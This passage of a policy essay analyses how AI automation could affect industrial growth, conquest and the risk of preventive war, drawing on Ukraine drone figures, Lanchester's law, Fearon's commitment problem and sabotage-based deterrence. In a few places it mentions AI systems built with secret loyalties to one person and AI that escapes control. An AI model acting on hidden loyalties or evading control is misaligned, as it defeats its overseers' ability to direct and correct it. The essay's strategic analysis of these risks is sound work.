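All these estimates assume that machines can do every task in production. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), if people still do some of the work and machines are a poor substitute for that work, adding machines cannot raise output past a ceiling. If people do one task in twenty and nothing can substitute for that task, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of twenty times what the same workforce could produce by doing everything itself. If some substitution is possible, the multiple can be several hundred.

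Binder also gets twentyfold growth in this case, but he expects machines to have learned the remaining task by the time the economy needs more people. Even if he is wrong and growth stops there, a state with twenty times its present weapons output could do enormous damage.

The gap between automating mental work and automating physical work could delay growth for much longer. Machines struggle with physical skills people find easy, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In one example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), there is enough computing power to automate cognitive work after 11.5 years, but not physical work until about year 92. These dates depend on illustrative numbers and are not a forecast. But if the gap were anything like that long, an army could have excellent planning software for decades while people still built its weapons.

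Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the late 1940s, which suggests the machinery is good enough and only the control is missing. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is real progress but still far from running a steelworks or repairing the machines that make other machines.

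*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, argues that people who expect bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth those bottlenecks would allow. This is a fair criticism, and Binder's work makes it easier to answer with numbers. But his calculations start from full automation, so they don't show whether it will happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says Binder's calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder concedes in the series that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

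One reader of the series doubted that anyone would want so much output, asking who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that rival powers could use it in an arms race, which can absorb any amount of production. This answers the objection about demand, but it means the fastest growth might depend on the rivalry that makes the growth dangerous.

### Regulation

Governments could choose to prevent an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares robots with fruit flies but grants that fruit flies don't need planning approval. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, claims that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But his faster estimates of four to eight months leave out permit delays.

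Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because industry would move to whichever country allowed it, and that country would soon be much richer. The 2023 review similarly concludes that preventing explosive growth would generally require lasting global cooperation, which might be infeasible.

Rules that restrain private companies may do little to restrain military production. A government that believes it is losing an arms race can exempt its own factories from planning law, and many governments have done something similar in wartime. A treaty would be a stronger restraint if inspectors could count factories and power stations, which are harder to hide than software.

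### Drone production and casualties in Ukraine

None of these calculations shows that more weapons lead to more violence. The war in Ukraine is a useful test because drone production has risen severalfold in a few years while the fighting has continued.

Figures for Ukraine's drone production vary widely. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that the country produces 10 million drones a year and gave a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026)). Independent analysts estimate about 4 million in 2025 and 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, expects 8 or 9 million in 2026 counting only the small drones that a pilot steers through a video link (UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million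 FPV drones this year* (2026)). Some of the disagreement may be about capacity rather than output. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes Zelensky's 10 million as capacity, although he spoke of what the country produces.

Russia appears to make fewer. Ukrainian intelligence puts its output at between 1.2 and 1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. President Vladimir Putin claimed that Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Either Russian production has hardly grown since then or the Ukrainian estimate is out of date.

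Neither country has production that expands itself. People still build the drones, and a Ukrainian deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that making 20 million a year would depend on money from allies. The war in Ukraine can therefore provide evidence only about the link between weapons output and violence.

The table compares Ukrainian drone production with Russian military casualties (killed and wounded). The 2024 production figure comes from Ukrainian officials. The casualty figures come from Britain's Ministry of Defence and rely heavily on counts by the Ukrainian army, which has an interest in high numbers.

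| Year | Ukrainian drones produced | Russian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Well below 1 million | About 253,000 |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | About 430,000 |
| 2025 | About 4 million | About 415,000 |
| 2026 | 5 to 10 million, depending on the source | No full-year figure |

Production and casualties both rose steeply in 2024. In 2025 production nearly doubled again, but casualties fell slightly. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. A likely explanation is that drones were partly replacing artillery, so their share of casualties could grow without raising the total.

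We have only a partial figure for 2026. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drone strikes had helped kill or badly wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers so far in the year, according to TechRadar, which warns that the number is hard to verify. If it covers the period to mid-July, Ukraine was making between 16 and 32 drones per casualty. We cannot compare the figure directly with the yearly totals, which include lighter wounds and casualties from other weapons.

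The comparison does not isolate the effect of drones, because other things changed too. Both armies have learned to jam drones, and Ukraine now makes interceptors to destroy them. Tactics have also changed. According to Firsov, as reported by UA.News, Russian assault groups could number in the dozens at the start of the full-scale invasion but now often consist of only a few people. With fewer soldiers in the open, an extra drone has fewer targets. Casualties also depend on how often commanders order attacks. And we do not know how many people would have died if Ukraine had had fewer drones and Russian troops had advanced further.

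Civilians have fewer ways to adapt than soldiers do. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine recorded about 31 per cent more civilian casualties in 2025 than in 2024, and casualties from short-range drones more than doubled. Long-range missiles and drones also contributed to the overall rise, so it cannot be attributed to drone production alone. Still, harm to people who cannot leave the area or defend themselves can grow while military casualties level off.

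## Conquest that pays for more conquest

A state can also increase its capacity to harm by taking what others have built. Conquest compounds only if its gains are cumulative, meaning that the conqueror gains more strength from what it takes than it loses in taking and holding it. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 overruns a neighbour with a strength of 20. It gains 10 by using half of the neighbour's resources, but it loses 3 in the fighting and needs 4 to garrison the territory. It ends up with 103, so it is slightly stronger when it attacks the next neighbour. If the garrison needed 8, the conqueror would end up with 99, and each similar victory would weaken it further.

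A conqueror's total gains grow exponentially only if it takes more each time, in proportion to its size, and it would soon run out of countries to take. A state with a quarter of the world's output could double its share only twice before it had everything. Conquest therefore reaches its limit much sooner than factory building does, though even those two doublings would probably require a world war.

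### Whether conquest pays

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that war is more likely when resources are cumulative, meaning that controlling some helps a state protect or acquire others. He thought this danger had declined in advanced economies because modern production depends on the free movement of information, and an occupier who censors and spies on people to keep control would stifle production.

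In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. He found that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He argues that economic development helps the occupier because it creates more ways to coerce people and gives them stronger motives to cooperate. As a cautious rule of thumb, he counts a conquered country as worth half as much as a committed ally of the same size.

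France is the most important case, since Liberman finds that it supplied about half of what Germany extracted from occupied western Europe. The collaborating government at Vichy had to pay 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation cost. The Germans spent the money on French goods, at an exchange rate that overvalued their own currency by about 50 per cent. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) calculate that the payments took 37 per cent of French output in 1941 and 55.5 per cent in 1943. These percentages are somewhat too high, because official output figures leave out a large black market. However, the percentages exclude loot worth 154 billion francs, about a third of which was military equipment.

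Occhino and colleagues also cite the historian Alan Milward's estimate that, over the whole war, Germany's revenue from all the countries it occupied equalled 40 per cent of what it raised through its own taxes. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports the judgement that Vichy's payments were probably the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact.

These figures show that conquest can be profitable, but not that it compounds. The French economy shrank under the occupation, so Germany was taking a larger share of a declining total. Liberman attributes the decline to a shortage of raw materials rather than to resistance. According to *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), a blog article, the German and Soviet economies were about the same size in 1938. Germany then took most of the continent and the Soviet Union lost about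 40 per cent of its economic base, yet the Soviet Union and its allies won. Germany's conquests had brought it more enemies as well as more resources.

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) argues that changes in how companies organise production have made conquering the most advanced economies much less rewarding. A car or a computer now passes through factories in several countries, so a conqueror may capture one stage of production and lose access to the rest. Foreign companies can also stop investing in the territory.

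Liberman and Brooks could both be right, because they are largely describing different economies. Liberman's best evidence comes from the first half of the twentieth century, when a conqueror could seize coal, steel and the factories that used them, all within a few hundred kilometres of one another. Conquest may still be profitable when the main asset seized is something like a mine, but much less so when it is a company that designs chips.

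### What robots would change

French officials and workers did much of the work of exploiting France. By contrast, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, German miners and railwaymen, with financial support from Berlin, refused for months to work for them. A conqueror with capable robots would not need local officials and workers to cooperate, and could use the robots to run the mines and trains.

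Robots could also make territory cheaper to hold. A common planning figure for occupying a hostile population is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which means 1.3 million people for a country of 65 million. Few rich countries could sustain that for long. If machines did most of the guarding, Liberman's conclusion might apply even to populations that refuse to collaborate.

But conquest could become deadlier if the conqueror no longer needed workers. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* quotes Liberman's finding that western Europeans contributed far more per person to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians. He attributes this partly to the western Europeans' willingness to collaborate. Germany therefore had an economic reason to keep French workers alive and fairly quiet. A conqueror whose robots did all the work would not have that reason,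 though it might not have a reason to kill anyone either.

Defenders can destroy or withhold some of what an invader wants. They can delete an AI model within minutes, and skilled engineers can flee or refuse to help. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. An invader who captured Taiwan's chip factories would still depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company that can reportedly disable them remotely. Captured robots might be locked, or secretly programmed to obey their former owner.

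A conqueror that already had better models would care less about losing the defender's. It would mainly want land, ore and power stations, which are harder to ruin completely, though a retreating army can flood a mine.

Fast growth at home also makes conquest less attractive early in an industrial explosion. Suppose a state overruns a country half its size and can use half of what it takes, a gain of 25 per cent. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year needs about 11 years to gain that much without fighting. An economy that doubles every year, as Binder estimates a fully automated one could, needs about four months. A war that halted growth for longer than that would leave such a state worse off than if it had stayed at peace. Conquest may become more attractive later, if a shortage of land or ore slows growth and a neighbour has plenty.

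### Lanchester's square law

Whether conquest pays also depends on how many forces the conqueror loses. In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of a battle between two forces with A and B units:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here a is the number of enemy units that each of A's units destroys per day, and b is the same rate for B's units. Each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength therefore depends on the square of its numbers but only on the first power of its quality. A force outnumbered four to one needs units sixteen times as effective to have an even chance.

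Suppose 4,000 units fight 1,000 of equal quality until the smaller force is gone. The larger force has √(4,000² − 1,000²), or about 3,873, survivors, so it loses about 127. It loses few because it destroys the enemy before the enemy can do much damage. The table compares this with Lanchester's linear law, which applies if units can only fight one against one and each side therefore loses the same number.

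| Attackers against 1,000 defenders | Attackers lost, square law | Attackers lost, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 382 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 268 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 127 | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 63 | 1,000 |

Under the square law, a conqueror that grows stronger with each victory will win the next one with fewer losses. But this depends on its victims fighting separately. An army of 4,000 that defeats four armies of 1,000 one after another still has 3,464 units at the end. If the four fight together, the two sides are equal and can destroy each other completely. An alliance is therefore much stronger than its members fighting one at a time, provided it forms before the first of them is defeated.

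The square law fits real battles poorly. An early test on the American landing at Iwo Jima in 1945 gave a close match, but there were no daily Japanese figures to check the model against. Later studies of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes had daily figures for both armies. Their results differed on which version of the equations came closest, and none showed that the square law fitted well. Commanders rarely fight until one force is gone, and terrain, surprise and supply can matter more than numbers.

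The law also assumes that every unit can find and fire at an enemy. Drone swarms over open ground might fit this assumption better than human armies, because machines don't panic and can all attack the same target. Fighters hiding in a city are much harder to find, so an invader could win the opening battle with as few losses as the square law predicts and then lose far more during the occupation.

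### Outgrowing the world without fighting

A leader in AI might not need to conquer anyone. Forethought asks whether one country could simply outgrow the rest of the world, meaning that it would come to produce almost all of the world's output. Ordinary exponential growth would not allow this, because two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. If Y₀ is the starting output, the post's simplified equation is

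Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with an output of 60, the rest of the world starts with 40, and k is 0.001 per year. After 10 years the outputs are 150 and 67. After 16 years they are 1,500 and 111, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 93 per cent. The equation breaks down soon afterwards, when it gives infinite output, but by then the leader may be far ahead.

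The leader must meet several conditions. It needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would give America about 70 per cent. The comparison has to use the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world, and a small economy has much more room to expand its share than the largest one does.

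The leader must also be willing to lose trade and must stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the weakest part of the argument. Rivals can take apart a robot they have bought, hack a laboratory or train their own models on the answers of a better one. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in countries such as Germany, which would then build the new robots. Blocking those sales would make America poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a coordinated alliance or a small group that had seized the government in a coup might block them anyway, but is unsure whether even that would be enough.

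A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who might leak them. The reader also thinks even a small nation with a sizeable head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

Current American policy does not meet the condition about copying. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial nations pulled ahead of the rest, and describes an effort to secure American dominance partly by exporting technology. These exports may make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they also give those countries the machines and software they would need to keep up.

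A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In one post, Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before rivals match its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Forethought originally thought this unlikely because it expected doublings to take about a year, though a later note calls the scenario more plausible. 80,000 Hours also thinks a country or company with exclusive access to the best technology could outgrow everyone else, but only with "a very concerted and well-coordinated effort".

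Even if a leader met every economic condition, its rivals might attack before it pulled too far ahead. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, so its conclusion covers only what an economy could do if nobody interfered.

### Decisive advantage and nuclear weapons

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to defeat all rivals combined or dictate terms to them. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose stricter definition requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Possible routes to such a lead include outgrowing the rest of the world and gaining military superiority.

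The main objection is that nuclear weapons allow a much weaker state to inflict unacceptable damage. The numerical advantage in Lanchester's arithmetic does not protect the attacker from this, because a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city however many drones the attacker has left. Suppose the weaker state has 50 warheads. The attacker destroys 90 per cent of them on the ground and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, so each warhead has a 1 per cent chance of arriving. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one arrives is about 39 per cent, rising to about 87 per cent with 200 warheads.

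Advanced AI might undermine a weaker state's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile launchers, disabling its command systems or building very large numbers of interceptors. The attacker would have to trust all of this to work the first time, against an enemy it could not fully observe. The weaker state could also respond by building more warheads or hiding them better. Cautious leaders might therefore not dare to use an advantage that looks decisive on paper, although reckless leaders might.

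Nuclear weapons have never prevented every kind of attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In both cases the attacker wanted limited territory rather than the destruction of a nuclear state. A nuclear state also can't easily use its arsenal to stop a rival from outgrowing it, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's factories is hard to believe. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they depend on an ally's promise to protect them.

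### Surrender or a long war

If one side's advantage is complete and obvious, the other may surrender almost at once. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, and only a few dozen people died. But people surrender more readily if they expect to survive, and people facing an automated empire might doubt, rightly or wrongly, that they would.

An incomplete advantage is more dangerous because it may be large enough for the attacker to expect a quick win but too small to produce one. A lead in AI would be especially easy to misjudge, since much of it would be software that rivals cannot see. The weaker side might resist when it had no chance of winning, or the stronger side might attack an enemy that was better prepared than it looked.

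Japan's wars show how conquest can lead to more conquest even when it uses up more resources than it brings in. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and developed its coal and steel for military use. In 1937 it went to war with the rest of China. Its commanders expected to win within months, but the war lasted eight years and killed well over ten million Chinese people. It also used up oil and metal that Japan had to import, and after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in 1941, the United States cut off oil exports. Japan then attacked the Dutch East Indies for their oil, and the United States and Britain because they could have interfered.

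## Fear of a rival's lead as a cause of war

Japan's leaders also attacked in December 1941 because they expected to be weaker if they waited. The embargo was draining their oil stocks, and the United States was building a navy that Japan could not match. A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from growing stronger. Such a war doesn't require hatred, or even a belief that the rival means harm now. A government that expects another country to gain a decisive lead in AI could reason the same way.

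### The commitment problem

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so in principle some deal would leave both better off than fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One reason is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it is stronger, because no court can hold a powerful state to its word. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, and that several apparently separate causes of war are forms of this problem.

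Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 today and 900 later. War destroys a tenth of it, and the winner takes the rest for good. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, so it expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 540 from war, and B expects 360. Both would do better if they agreed that A would get 600, made up of all of today's 100 and 500 of the later 900, and B would get the remaining 400.

But suppose B is growing, and A's chance of winning will later be only 30 per cent. By then A could expect 0.3 × 0.9 × 900 = 243 from fighting, so B would have no reason to give it more. A would end up with 343 instead of the promised 600. B may be sincere when it makes the promise, but A cannot rely on it and does better to fight now.

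Suppose p is A's later chance of winning. Even if B lets A have all of today's prize, peace is worth only 100 + 810p to A, so A prefers war unless p stays above about 54 per cent. This assumes that B will later concede only what A could win by force. If A could bargain hard enough to keep everything that peace saves, the threshold would fall to 43 per cent.

When the prize's value arrives matters as much as the shift in power. If the prize were worth 500 today and 500 later, A could take the first 500 and expect 135 afterwards, so it would prefer peace even though its chance of winning would fall to 30 per cent. The risk of war arises when most of the value comes after the shift, and people who expect an industrial explosion think this is true of AI.

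The cost of war matters too. The table keeps the original prize and changes only how much of it a war destroys.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Later chance of winning that A needs to prefer peace |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | None; A always prefers peace |

A nuclear war would belong at the bottom of the table, but an attacker would place it near the top if it believed it had a decisive advantage and could disarm its rival before any missile was launched.

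A does not have to be sure that it will fall behind to prefer war. In the original example, if A thinks its chance of winning will either stay at 60 per cent or drop to 30, it prefers war once the probability of the drop exceeds about 19 per cent. These thresholds aren't forecasts, because real leaders also care about allies, voters and their own survival, and few wars give the winner everything. But they show why a modest suspicion could be dangerous if the stakes seemed high enough.

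### Whether leaders believe in a decisive lead, and could see it

Burdette and Demelash studied this danger for RAND, an American research organisation. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper concludes that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that government advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the balance of power might frighten them into attacking, but keeping leaders ignorant would leave them unprepared.

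Many influential people believe that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise every opponent easily. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect automated research to widen a small lead until nobody can close it, and then to produce missile defences, drone swarms and cyber attacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". But the supporters quoted in the paper are mostly researchers, executives and analysts, who do not command armies. Other experts in its survey expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without letting any one country prevail over the rest.

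Evidence about heads of government is thinner. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". He could have meant that the winner would dominate the world, or only that it would gain trade and prestige. American policy suggests a milder view than the dominance doctrine. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington restricts China's access to the best chips but still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor. A government convinced that AI would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy such hardware.

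Leaders might also misjudge a rival's lead. Analysts can use satellite images to find a data centre and estimate its power supply, but not to detect a better training method. Leaders could therefore miss a real lead until it was too late to act, or imagine one that did not exist. The United States and its allies made a mistake like the second in 2003, when they invaded Iraq partly to remove a nuclear programme that Iraq had abandoned in 1991.

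### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think states could prevent a decisive lead without going to war. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), they propose "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), describes it as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, under which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The sabotage could range from covert cyber attacks on a training run to bombing the data centre. If each state expects its bid to fail, it has little reason to make one. Hendrycks and his co-authors say MAIM already roughly describes the position of the major powers.

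The worked example supports part of their case. If A could reliably sabotage B's project and keep its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, peace would be worth 586 to it, more than the 540 it expects from war. Easy and reliable sabotage would therefore remove the motive for preventive war.

It is much less clear that sabotage would work reliably. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its models in several places. If it is six months ahead and each successful attack sets it back two months, a rival would need three successful attacks to catch up, and would have to expect retaliation after the first.

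Better security could also push a saboteur towards more violent methods. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make them harder to steal. Isolation also makes the clusters harder to hack, and a rival who cannot hack a data centre may consider bombing it. Such a strike would have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States, although not to stop an AI project.

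The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what triggers the response. Launching a missile is a single unmistakable act, and a state can avoid retaliation by not doing it. AI progress is gradual and most of it has civilian uses, so each government would have to judge when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. With a low threshold it might attack a harmless project, and with a high one its sabotage might come too late. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes using threats of war between major powers to limit AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

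### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that rivals might fight to keep from each other. In the main cases, governments responded very differently to a rival's pursuit of them.

| Programme | What rivals did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | Some Americans urged preventive war; the government did not attack | First Soviet test in 1949 |
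| China, 1963–1964 | American officials studied strikes and sounded out Moscow | First Chinese test in 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq pursued a bomb in secret |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared strikes, then negotiated a freeze | First North Korean test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 2003 | An American-led coalition invaded | Inspectors found no active nuclear programme |
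| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria did not retaliate |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles in return, and was in conflict with the United States again in 2026 |

In every case where a state attacked, the target was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union or China to keep it from getting the bomb. The Soviet case is especially significant because the United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and could expect to lose that advantage. It had few bombs at first, though, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe.

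This record makes a deliberate American or Chinese war over AI look unlikely, since each can already destroy the other's cities, but seven cases are too few to rule it out. American leaders in 1949 also knew roughly what they stood to lose. A rival's bomb would end their monopoly, but they would keep their own weapons and could deter its use. According to the dominance doctrine, the loser of an AI race would have no deterrent left, and leaders who believed this would have a stronger motive for war than Truman did. The record is less reassuring for smaller countries, because a regional power trying to build its own advanced AI might face the kind of air strike that Iraq and Syria did.

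### How war speeds up automation, and automation adds to fear

Fear can make a rivalry more dangerous long before anyone attacks. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they take similar steps and nobody ends up more secure. The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which prompted the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal. Richardson's arms race equations model the same reaction.

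War gives governments a further reason to automate their militaries. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers on both sides have built drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Automation also appeals because soldiers are scarce and slow to train. Other armies study the results and buy similar weapons, which gives their rivals something new to fear. If that fear led to more wars, and those wars led to more automation, each war could make another more likely.

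Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, an August paper, trace much of this loop. They study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that do not pit great powers against each other, and ask whether these make a great-power war more likely. Their evidence is uneven across the loop:

- China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and AI capabilities tested in battle are already spreading. The paper treats both as observed facts.
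- Smaller wars are "likely" to accelerate military competition in AI. On the British intelligence scale that the paper uses, the word means a chance of 55 to 75 per cent.
- It is uncertain whether faster competition makes great-power war more likely. According to the paper, this depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.
- Wartime urgency might lead armies to deploy AI that they cannot properly control. Kempkey and colleagues call this plausible but highly conditional, because armies also want weapons that behave predictably.

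These judgements concern only the direction of an effect, not its size. They also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get very capable AI, which may happen slowly or hardly at all.

Small wars can also draw in great powers that back opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues represent this risk by multiplying the probabilities of each step. Suppose great powers join opposite sides in half of small wars, a fifth of those cases produce strong pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse nine in ten of these. One small war in a hundred would then lead to a great-power war. If diplomats defused only eight in ten, it would be one in fifty. The numbers are invented, but they show why Kempkey and colleagues worry about AI that shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for a patron to deny involvement or restrain its ally. No proxy conflict led to a great-power war during the Cold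 War, which they attribute to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded.

The whole loop would compound only if each round of conflict caused enough new automation and fear to produce more conflict than the round before. The paper gives no figure for this, and the link from automation to war is the least certain. There is good evidence so far that war speeds up automation, but very little that automation has started a war.

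### The same fear inside a state

Governments can fear people in their own capital as much as foreign rivals. The political scientist Philip Roessler studied African rulers who shared power with armed allies they distrusted. In "The Enemy Within" (2011), he found that excluding an ethnic group from government makes its members less likely to stage a coup but raises the risk of civil war. In July 1998, Congo's president, Laurent Kabila, ordered out the Rwandan troops who had helped bring him to power the year before. War broke out within days and drew in several other countries.

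The commitment problem is the same. Each partner would prefer to share power, but neither can promise to keep sharing once it controls the army. Advanced AI could make this worse if whoever seized a state first could hold it permanently. A president might suspect that the head of an AI company had built secret loyalties into military systems, while the head suspected that the president was about to take over the company. Either might act first out of fear, even without wanting to rule alone. If inspectors could not rule out secret loyalties, the suspicion could be just as strong when there were none.

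Within a country, working courts and elections weaken this fear because the losers can expect to keep their freedom and compete again. Nothing equivalent exists between states. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved much suspicion about who would control military AI, but both sides took it to judges. That protection depends on the people with weapons accepting the judges' decisions. If machines obeyed one person over the law, his rivals would have much more reason to act before he did.

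### Verification and agreed pacing

A rival that fears falling behind would be less afraid if it could check how fast the other side was progressing. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses. Software is harder to inspect, and an inspector who saw enough to verify an agreement might also learn the developer's secrets or where sabotage would do the most damage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have argued that arms control is hardest for technologies like AI, whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are spread through the whole economy. Both later contributed, with Fearon, to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

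An agreement to pace AI development would slow the shift in power itself. In the worked example, A prefers peace if its chance of winning a later war falls from 60 to 55 per cent, but prefers war now if it falls to 50. Slower progress would give the two sides time to make a new bargain after each small change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in AI, and he returned to the subject on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for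 limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

These proposals are for American companies and would not necessarily calm China. Amodei also backed three bills that would tighten export controls on AI chips and related technology. Slower AI development in America could reassure Beijing, but tighter controls could convince it that Washington means to keep China permanently behind. In December several leading Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. They favoured working with the United States on safety, and one, Gong Ke, suggested compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

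Some RAND researchers look for ways to reduce the danger however fast AI advances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI. A country that expects to survive being second has less reason to attack the leader, though its rivals might see the same preparations as a threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that risks such as misuse and AI that escapes control could create conditions for cooperation.

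### The US-China channel

On 25 and 26 September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release.

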